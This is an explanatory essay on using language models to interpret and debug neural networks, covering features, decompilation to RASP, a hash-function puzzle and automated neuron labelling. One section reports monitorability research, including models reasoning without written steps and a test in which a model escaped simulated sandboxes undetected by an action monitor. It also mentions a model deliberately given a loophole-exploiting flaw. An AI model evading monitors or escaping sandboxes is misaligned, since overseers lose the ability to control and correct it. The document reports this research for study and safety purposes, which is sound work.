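# Using Language Models to Interpret and Debug Other Neural Networks, and Why the Questions Are Hard to Frame

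## What is inside a neural network, and what a language model could be asked to do with it

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control them. Language models are neural networks, as are most systems that recognise images or predict protein structures. Their developers can print out every number inside them but mostly cannot explain what those numbers do. One response is to have a language model, the explainer, describe, question or experiment on a second network, the target model.

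### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors, and the smallest unit that does the arithmetic is a neuron.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 1.5 and −2. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 1.5 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 1. A fixed rule then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the output is 1. If the inputs are 1 and 2 instead, the sum is −2.5 and the output is 0. Neurons in real networks have far more inputs, and many use a smoother rule. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same whatever the input. The outputs are called activations, and they exist only while the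 network processes a particular input.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that training starts from random weights. The model guesses the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. No person chooses the individual weights, so we can't ask a designer why one of them is 1.5.

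Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, the vector for each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Suppose the stream for one token is (2, 1) and the neuron described above takes it as input, giving an activation of 1. A second set of weights determines what the neuron adds to the stream. If it adds (0.5, 0) per unit of activation, the stream becomes (2.5, 1). Other components, called attention heads, copy information from the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers often measure activations in the residual stream because each layer passes its results on through it.

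### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious way to inspect a network is one neuron at a time, and this worked fairly well in early research on image models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recounts that researchers found neurons for cars and for wheels, and could see that the car neuron responded to wheels underneath. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded, then tried the same approach on language models. A few neurons made sense, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

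The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. For example, suppose a network has two numbers to store things in and three concepts to track. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later neuron uses that concept's direction as its weights. When only the first concept is present, the check for it gives 1 and the other two checks give −0.5, which the rule about negative sums turns into zero. Three concepts therefore fit into two numbers, but when two of them appear together, each registers at only half strength. The first number also changes with all three concepts, which makes it polysemantic. Researchers dispute how well real networks fit this picture.

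A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers interpret as representing one concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to convert each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Its researchers have found features in various models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent".

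A probe works in the other direction, from a concept to the activations. The researcher picks a concept, gathers activations from texts with and without it, and trains a small classifier, often a single weighted sum, to tell the two groups apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

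One way to find out is steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and observes the output. In the earlier example, adding (0, 3) to the stream (2, 1) gives the neuron an input of (2, 4), which lowers its sum to −5 and its output from 1 to 0. On a larger scale, Anthropic amplified one feature in a version of Claude until the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations.

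Features and neurons connect into circuits, sets of components that together carry out one task. Amodei writes that when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

### Why people cannot do this by hand

The first difficulty is the size of the networks. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Olah, an interpretability researcher, guessed that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions. Covering even 100 billion would take two million circuits of that size.

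Working with features makes the job smaller, but still too large. A person who spent one minute on each of Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million features, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 250 years. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would take over 8,000 years at the same pace. Neither figure includes time to study how the features interact.

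The other problem, which hiring more people would not solve, is that networks often do things in ways that no person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators recognised only in retrospect. They also cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Quanta Magazine describes further difficulties with experiments that remove parts of a network. Several clusters of components may do exactly the same thing, and when researchers switch one part off, others sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function. A simple removal test can therefore show little effect even when the part matters a good deal.

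### Why internals matter more than they did

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Until recently, reading these steps gave a person or a second model an easier way to follow what a model was doing, but they are becoming weaker evidence.

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results on monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system when it does something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Their central finding concerns reasoning that a model does not write down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without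 written working, mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate attempt to measure the same ability, puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

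The trend toward unwritten reasoning will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and to some architectural changes. Developers pursue better pretraining anyway, so they would get more unwritten reasoning without aiming for it.

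Monitors can watch a model's actions instead, but AISI found limits there too. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected, against less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

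A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down must hold its intermediate results in its activations. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to want those activations in readable form, even if the methods for reading them are immature.

### What a language model could do

The proposal to use a language model as explainer comes in five forms, which differ mainly in what the explainer gets to see.

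The most literal approach is to give the language model the target model's weights and ask what they compute, as a programmer might paste in unfamiliar code. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, with no tools. It identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reproduces the near-perfect identification of games but attributes it mostly to the input layer, the first weights applied to the data. The networks are also tiny. A small language model with 800 million weights has about 46,000 times as many as the Breakout network.

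Labelling a network's parts is an easier task for the explainer. The researcher collects passages on which one neuron or feature is strongly active, and the explainer proposes a short description of what they have in common. It sees the text and activation values but not the weights. Anthropic has used AI systems this way to name the features that its sparse autoencoders find. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. Labelling is part of the second step, so someone still has to test the labels.

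An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in activation vectors from inside the target model and answer questions about them in words. The user has to know what to ask, for instance what language the input was in or whether the target model is about to refuse a request.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. One model turns the activation into a passage of text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The text may mention something that investigators had not thought to look for.

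The explainer can also run experiments. It writes inputs, runs the target model on them, records activations, changes some of them and revises its guess. One common experiment copies activations from one prompt into the model as it processes another, and Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used it to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. This kind of work can take a long time. When Takehi and colleagues had Astra look for ways to make a small language model better at mathematics, the strongest attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours (Franzen, 2026, *Like gene editing for neural networks*).

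### Interpreting and debugging

Interpreting a network means saying what it computes. Sharkey and colleagues hold that somebody understands a network only if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Debugging means finding the cause of unwanted behaviour and removing it. Interpretation of the fish classifier is finished once somebody establishes that it responds to fingers. Debugging starts with a judgement that this response is a fault, which it would not be in a system for sorting anglers' holiday photographs, and ends only when the classifier recognises fish without the fingers.

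Researchers can also diagnose a flaw without repairing it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers call such a model a model organism. It is useful for testing diagnostic methods because they already know what the flaw is.

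Astra repaired a fault in the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B by removing a direction associated with repetition from some of the weights, changing 0.016% of them in total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that ran on until they hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. But Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, which is how Qwen's makers ship it. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Astra therefore found and largely removed a real looping fault, but there is little sign that the edit made the model better at mathematics, as the researchers had asked.

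## Whether a neural network is enough like a computer program for a language model to read

One argument for using a language model to explain other networks has three premises: language models read, write and repair code well; a trained network is a kind of program; and skill with human-written code carries over to the programs that training produces. If all three hold, a language model could read a network roughly as it reads a software project. The first premise is well supported. The second is true, but in a sense that helps the argument less than one would hope, and there is little direct evidence for the third.

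### How well language models handle ordinary code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, now double about every 3.6 months.

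The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

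A more important caveat for interpretability, noted in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Explanations of what a network computes usually lack the kind of tests a programmer can run on a repaired function, so they are probably among the tasks on which models do worse.

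The most prominent recent example of AI reading code is the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. Researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model, as Sabin reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026). The flaws let attackers take over a server without a password, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes in October 2026. Security researchers had become sceptical of AI-generated bug reports because many had been trivial or wrong, but these two flaws were real and serious. They had been in PHP for decades, and exploiting them took a long and complicated chain of steps.

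Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, relays OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did. But people had already found part of it. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the history of one flaw goes back to a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team then debated how to fix it without breaking other software, and the work stalled, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run an attacker's code. Reviews in 2026, several of which used AI tools, made the full impact clear, and from 11 August the fix was the team's top priority. For that flaw, the new audits mainly added an understanding of what the faulty code allowed. Reading code well enough to work that out is difficult, so this example supports the first premise well.

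It also helps the language model that PHP's source code is public, its variables have names, and programmers have left comments and documentation explaining what the parts are for.

### In what sense a network is a program

Taken literally, the second premise is true. A neuron with weights 1.5 and −2 is one line of code:

```
n3 = max(0, 1.5*n1 - 2*n2)
```

Anyone could print out a whole network this way. But suppose the same line came from a library's accounting software:

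```
fine = max(0, 1.5*days_late - 2*books_donated)
```

The two versions do the same arithmetic, but a reader can understand what is going on only from the second. The library charges 1.50 for each day a book is late, takes off 2 for each book the borrower donates, and never lets the fee fall below zero. A network consists entirely of lines like the first version.

Programmers do sometimes face code in that condition. Before a computer runs a program, a compiler usually translates the source code into a binary, a long string of numerical instructions without comments and mostly without names. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to something a person can read. In 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared interpretability to this work and matched up the parts:

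| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The comparison with programs gives a reason to read a network's weights. A black-and-white image of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, so nobody can learn what an image classifier does by trying every input. Ordinary programs have just as many possible inputs, but programmers can understand them because the code is a finite description that covers every input. The weights are also a finite description. Olah concedes that there may be a great many weights, but points out that people eventually make sense of operating systems, which are also very large.

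A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory into variables and work out what each one represents, because a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for. Computer memory is fairly easy to divide, because processors handle whole bytes and most bytes hold one thing. A neural network's activations are harder to divide, because many neurons are polysemantic and nothing in the weights marks where one feature ends and the next begins. Olah regards finding meaningful variables as the central task of the field, and calls the prospect of reading a program whose memory does not divide into them "terrifying".

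In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah observes that ordinary software goes from goals to source code to binary, while training goes straight from an objective to weights. A reverse engineer studying a binary knows that a readable version once existed. A network may never have had one for reverse engineering to recover, and the shortest accurate description of some part of it could be nearly as long as the weights themselves.

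Plenty of ordinary code is numerical, and engineers read it without trouble. So the other objection some people raise, that networks handle continuous numbers like 0.4173 while code works in discrete steps, seems weaker. It does show that we need a standard for calling code "the same program" as a network. Requiring identical outputs to the last decimal place would be pointless, since the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware. A more useful standard is that the code could replace the network with no loss of accuracy, which allows rounding weights and dropping those that have no effect.

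The argument therefore depends on a stronger premise than the literal one: the weights must contain a much shorter program with parts that a reader can name. Whether they do is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to answer it for very small networks.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. A program starts with two of them, the tokens and their position numbers, and builds others with five functions. Here is a short program, in simplified notation, that marks every letter occurring more than once in a word:

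```
same     = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count    = SelectorWidth(same)
repeated = Map(count, c > 1)
```

For the input "banana", the first line compares each position with every position, including itself, and records which pairs hold the same letter. The second counts the matches at each position, giving 1 for the b, 3 for each a and 2 for each n. The third applies a simple test to each count, so the program marks every letter except the b.

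The two remaining functions are Aggregate and SequenceMap. Aggregate fetches values from the positions that Select picks out. If Select picks out the position before each letter, Aggregate turns "banana" into a blank followed by "banan". SequenceMap combines two sequences position by position, for instance by adding them. In a transformer, attention heads implement Select and Aggregate, and neurons implement Map and SequenceMap.

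Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. Researchers therefore know the correct explanation of the network in advance, which is very rare.

### Getting programs back out of weights

A compiler can supply examples for learning the reverse translation, from weights to programs. For *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) wrote an algorithm that generates random RASP programs, compiled about 533,000 of them with Tracr, and trained a decompiler on the pairs of weights and programs. The decompiler is a transformer with a design adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper. It takes in weights instead of sound, one matrix at a time, and outputs RASP code.

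On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's outputs were identical to the original, and 73% computed the same thing. The second figure is higher because different code can behave identically. In one case, the decompiler wrote a function that turns negative numbers into zero where the original took absolute values. Both were applied to a count, which can't be negative, so the two programs were equivalent.

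Those are good scores on an easy version of the problem. Weights from Tracr are mostly zeros in neat blocks, while training produces dense weights with little visible structure. The programs were only 5 to 12 lines long, and the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could read. At that ratio, a small language model with 800 million weights would need a decompiler with about 800 billion.

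By 2026 researchers could do the same for some networks that had learned their task by ordinary training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use a dialect they call D-RASP and no learned decompiler. They first rewrite the transformer as a D-RASP program that computes exactly the same function. Where the transformer adds everything into one residual stream, the program keeps a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers. Most of these variables then represent tokens or positions, which a person can understand, rather than unlabelled directions. The rewriting is exact only if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector according to its own spread, can be replaced with multiplication by fixed numbers.

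The resulting program is accurate but far too long. In a network with four attention heads per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head compares every variable with every other, so the number of lines grows with the square of the number of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

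Huang and colleagues then prune the program. They attach adjustable gates to parts of it and train the gates to shut off as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Both versions of the most-frequent-character program shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and pick the most common one. Finally, the researchers try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a fixed library, such as "select the position with the same token" or "select the previous position". They count the result as a success if the short program matches the network's predictions at every position that matters on at least 90% of inputs.

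The method's success depended heavily on whether the network had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. They found networks that generalised to the longer strings on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and the method recovered a program for all eight. Networks also generalised on 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), and the method recovered programs for 9 of them. It recovered no programs for the three algorithmic tasks and three formal languages where no network generalised.

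One of the recovered programs handles nested brackets up to four deep. It calculates the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far and applies one function to them to get the set of symbols that may come next. If the input so far is "((()", three brackets have opened and one has closed, so the depth is two. The program allows another opening bracket because the depth is below four, and a closing bracket because something is open, but the string may not end yet. After "((((" it rules out a fifth opening bracket. The function applied to the proportions did not match anything in the library, so Huang and colleagues worked out its behaviour by feeding it sample inputs and looking at the results. Part of this four-line program is therefore still a small neural network that people interpret by hand.

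The method works on networks that learned the rule and fails on those that did not, which limits its use for debugging, because the networks that did not learn the rule are the ones with a fault to find. Huang and colleagues see this as a fact about transformers rather than a flaw in the method, since a network that relies on many entangled rules of thumb has no short program to extract. That is a fair reply, but it means the second premise, in the strong form the argument needs, may be false of many faulty networks. They also tried requiring the program to match the network only on strings of the length it was trained on. The method then succeeded on some of the networks where it had failed, but the programs might not match the network on longer strings, so they would not explain why it goes wrong there.

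The networks in this study are also tiny GPT-2-style transformers, each trained on one formal task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they find it plausible that one contains short programs for particular jobs. Their method recovered a copying program that finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats the token that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads that do the same thing in real language models.

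*Opening the AI black box*, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, describes a different approach, a system called MIPS that turns recurrent networks into Python. These networks read an input one item at a time and keep a running list of numbers as memory. Suppose such a network tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its memory might hover near 0.02 after an even number and near 0.97 after an odd number. MIPS detects these clusters, labels them 0 and 1, and tabulates which label follows each combination of label and input. It then looks for a formula that fits the table, here "flip the label whenever the input is 1", and writes it as code. In cases like this one, the network can be written as a program even though its numbers are continuous, because it uses only two states.

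MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not. We can learn little about reading networks from this comparison, because GPT-4 was never shown a network and wrote its code from a description of each task in words. MIPS also had an advantage over a debugger because it searched through many network designs for the simplest one that performed each task perfectly, whereas a debugger has to work with the network it is given.

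### Whether skill with code carries over

None of these three methods uses a language model to read the network. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler was trained only on weights and RASP programs, with no English text. Huang and colleagues use numerical optimisation and a fixed library, and MIPS uses clustering and formula-fitting. Their results are evidence that some networks contain readable programs, which bears on the second premise but does not support the third.

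The third premise may be the weak point because networks come with far fewer explained examples than code does. Language models learned to read code from an enormous amount of it, much of it with names, comments and discussion attached. Binaries lack these, but anyone can produce training examples by compiling source code and keeping both versions. Thurnherr and Riesen note that hardly any pairs of network weights and explanations exist, so they had to generate their own with Tracr. Tracr's weights look so unlike trained ones that training on them may not help much with real networks.

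The most direct evidence in favour is still that GPT-6 Astra identified Breakout from a network's weights. That ability apparently depends mostly on the input layer, so it is less impressive as reading. It is a little like recognising a tax program from the boxes on its form without following any of the calculations.

Having a decompiler extract the program and a language model explain it looks more promising than having the language model do everything. Thurnherr and Riesen remark that even their short RASP programs can take a person several minutes to understand, but current language models are very good at working out what a dozen lines of unfamiliar code do. The code argument could then apply to the decompiler's output, and the unsolved problem would be getting a decompiler to work on anything large.

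### A network that computes a hash function

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows what can remain unknown even after somebody has identified the program. The firm published the weights of a network that takes in text and outputs 0 for almost every input, and asked people to work out what it does. Its designer built the network by hand from logic gates, so all the weights are whole numbers, and it resembles a computer program far more than any trained network does. Jane Street's account follows a university student, Alex, who solved the puzzle.

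Alex began at the end of the network, where the last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target x, the layers compute

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 × max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1).

If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one too high, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and if v is one too low, all three terms are 0. Other mismatches also give 0. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the final output is 1 only if every number matches. Alex could read the targets directly from the weights, but still had to find an input that makes the rest of the network produce them.

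The rest of the network had thousands of layers. Alex first treated it as a search problem and translated the layers into equations and inequalities for a solver, which ran but did not finish. Merging redundant neurons cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still made no progress. Alex then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and rewrote everything in terms of true-or-false variables. A day of computation reduced the number of variables from 200,000 to 20,000, but no further.

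Alex made a breakthrough by considering how the puzzle's author would make a network resist search. The author would build in a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of numbers. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT confirmed that common hash functions work in 32 blocks. Alex ran some text through the network, computed several hashes of the same text with ordinary software, and compared them with the activations just before the final check. The activations matched the md5 hash.

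Alex now knew the program and the exact output it had to produce, but not the input. An md5 hash has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Finding a match by trying a billion random inputs a second would take roughly 10²² years.

The identification was not quite right either, because the network's output differed from md5 for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex asked Gemini, Google's language model, for an implementation of md5 and matched the network's neurons to the variables in that code. After two days, he traced the difference to a circuit that stored the length of the input incorrectly. The error looked like a deliberate back door, but Jane Street replied that it was an accident the network's designer had not known about. It did not help in reversing the hash.

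The solution was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried the 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but that list was too short, and a longer one worked. The hints that pointed to this format, including the sample input "vegetable dog", were in the puzzle's description and code, not in the weights. Identifying md5 was still essential because it replaced a network of thousands of layers with a function that a computer can evaluate very quickly. But the last step was a search, and information about the person who set the puzzle made that search feasible.

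Language models helped by answering questions about hash functions and writing a standard piece of code, which they had learned to do from human software. But Alex read the network, using plots, solvers and tests.

### Why knowing the program does not settle what it will output

The puzzle is an instance of a general limit that also applies to ordinary software. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what a program does, rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the property holds.

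No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever prints YES. To see why, suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints YES. The new program prints YES exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

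Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and often do. The theorem also depends on programs having unlimited time and memory. A network that reads an input of limited length and produces one output always finishes, and in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. The theorem becomes relevant again when a language model works as an agent that can write unlimited notes to outside storage, because the whole system can then behave like a general program.

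For a network on its own, the obstacle is the amount of work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. One might hope that reading the weights always provides a shortcut, and there is good reason to think it does not. Take a logical condition such as "A or not B or C", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. A single neuron can detect when it fails:

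max(0, B − A − C)

This neuron outputs 1 when B is true and the other two are false, the one case that breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron for each condition on a long list and output max(0, 1 − the sum of these neurons). The output is then 1 only when every condition holds. Asking whether this network can ever output 1 is the same as asking whether some choice of true and false satisfies the whole list. That is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of it in a reasonable time. The question is this hard even though the network has only two layers of neurons and every weight in it has an obvious meaning.

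Real networks are not usually built to be this difficult, and with some programs a reader can easily see what is true for every input. The bracket program allows another opening bracket only when fewer than four are open, so it can never permit a fifth level, however long the string. Whether the same is true of the network depends on how closely the program matches it. Huang and colleagues measure the match on randomly drawn inputs and accept a 90% match, which is reasonable for finding out what a network mostly does but a poor guide to what it might do once. The hash network outputs 0 on almost every input, so a one-line program that always outputs 0 would pass the same test with a nearly perfect score.

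## Having a language model describe one neuron or feature at a time

Recovering a whole program from a network's weights has worked only on tiny networks. Describing one neuron or feature in a few words is less ambitious, and a language model can attempt it on networks of any size. Checking whether the description is correct is the hard part.

### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2

The standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Working at OpenAI, they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, lay out the procedure:

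1. The target model processes 50,000 passages. GPT-4 receives the 20 on which the neuron was most active, with the activation values, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4, now acting as a simulator, sees only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated numbers score about 0.

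The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a neuron that is mainly active on "stop" when it follows a word like "don't". The activations below are made up.

| | Don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negative word" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

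The real activations average 2, so their differences from the average are −2, 7, −1, −2, −2 and 0. The first set of predictions averages 1, with differences of −1, 5, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists of differences position by position and adding the products gives 42. The squared differences add up to 62 for the real activations and 30 for the predictions, so the correlation is 42 / √(62 × 30) = 0.97. Predicting 6 instead of 9 does not lower the correlation, because correlation ignores scale.

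The same calculation for the second description gives 63 / √(62 × 108) = 0.77. That description is wrong about the bus stop but still gets a fairly high score. Researchers call this method simulation scoring, and EleutherAI points out that it is generally lenient toward descriptions that are too broad.

Even so, the "vast majority" of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI, which published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Most of the well-explained neurons were also not very interesting. Scores rose with more capable explainers but fell sharply as the target model got larger, which is a problem for anyone hoping to label the neurons of a modern model.

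A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no simple pattern to find. Bills and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by searching for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for the directions. Some improvement was inevitable because the search looked for high scores, but the size of the gap suggested that the low scores were due in large part to neurons lacking simple patterns.

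### What makes a description correct

Simulation scoring only checks whether a description predicts a neuron's activations on a small sample of text. Somebody debugging a network needs a description that covers everything that activates the neuron, including rare cases, and helps predict how changing the neuron's activation affects the output.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions against these stricter requirements. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored 0.8 or more. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and on average the neuron was active on 64% of those words. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of these. One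 neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

A partly wrong description can still score well because the test passages may not include text that would reveal the error. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "year 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Among the 300 neurons, higher simulation scores were not associated with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

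This test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as active, however weak. OpenAI had claimed only that its high-scoring descriptions accounted for most of the neurons' strongest activations. Some of the errors may therefore involve activations too weak to matter, a question central to the later dispute about neurons.

The causal results are harder to explain away. Suppose a group of neurons represents years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a researcher replaces those neurons' activations with their activations on "The year after 2000 is", the answer should change to 2001. Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions. On most tasks, the chosen neurons affected the answer about as much as neurons picked at random. The descriptions did better than chance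 only for numbers, and even there a simple search for neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words did much better. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

A description of what activates a neuron can be accurate without explaining the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help count sentences. A neuron can also have a consistent effect even when its inputs seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the token "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automated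 description of those inputs does not mention John.

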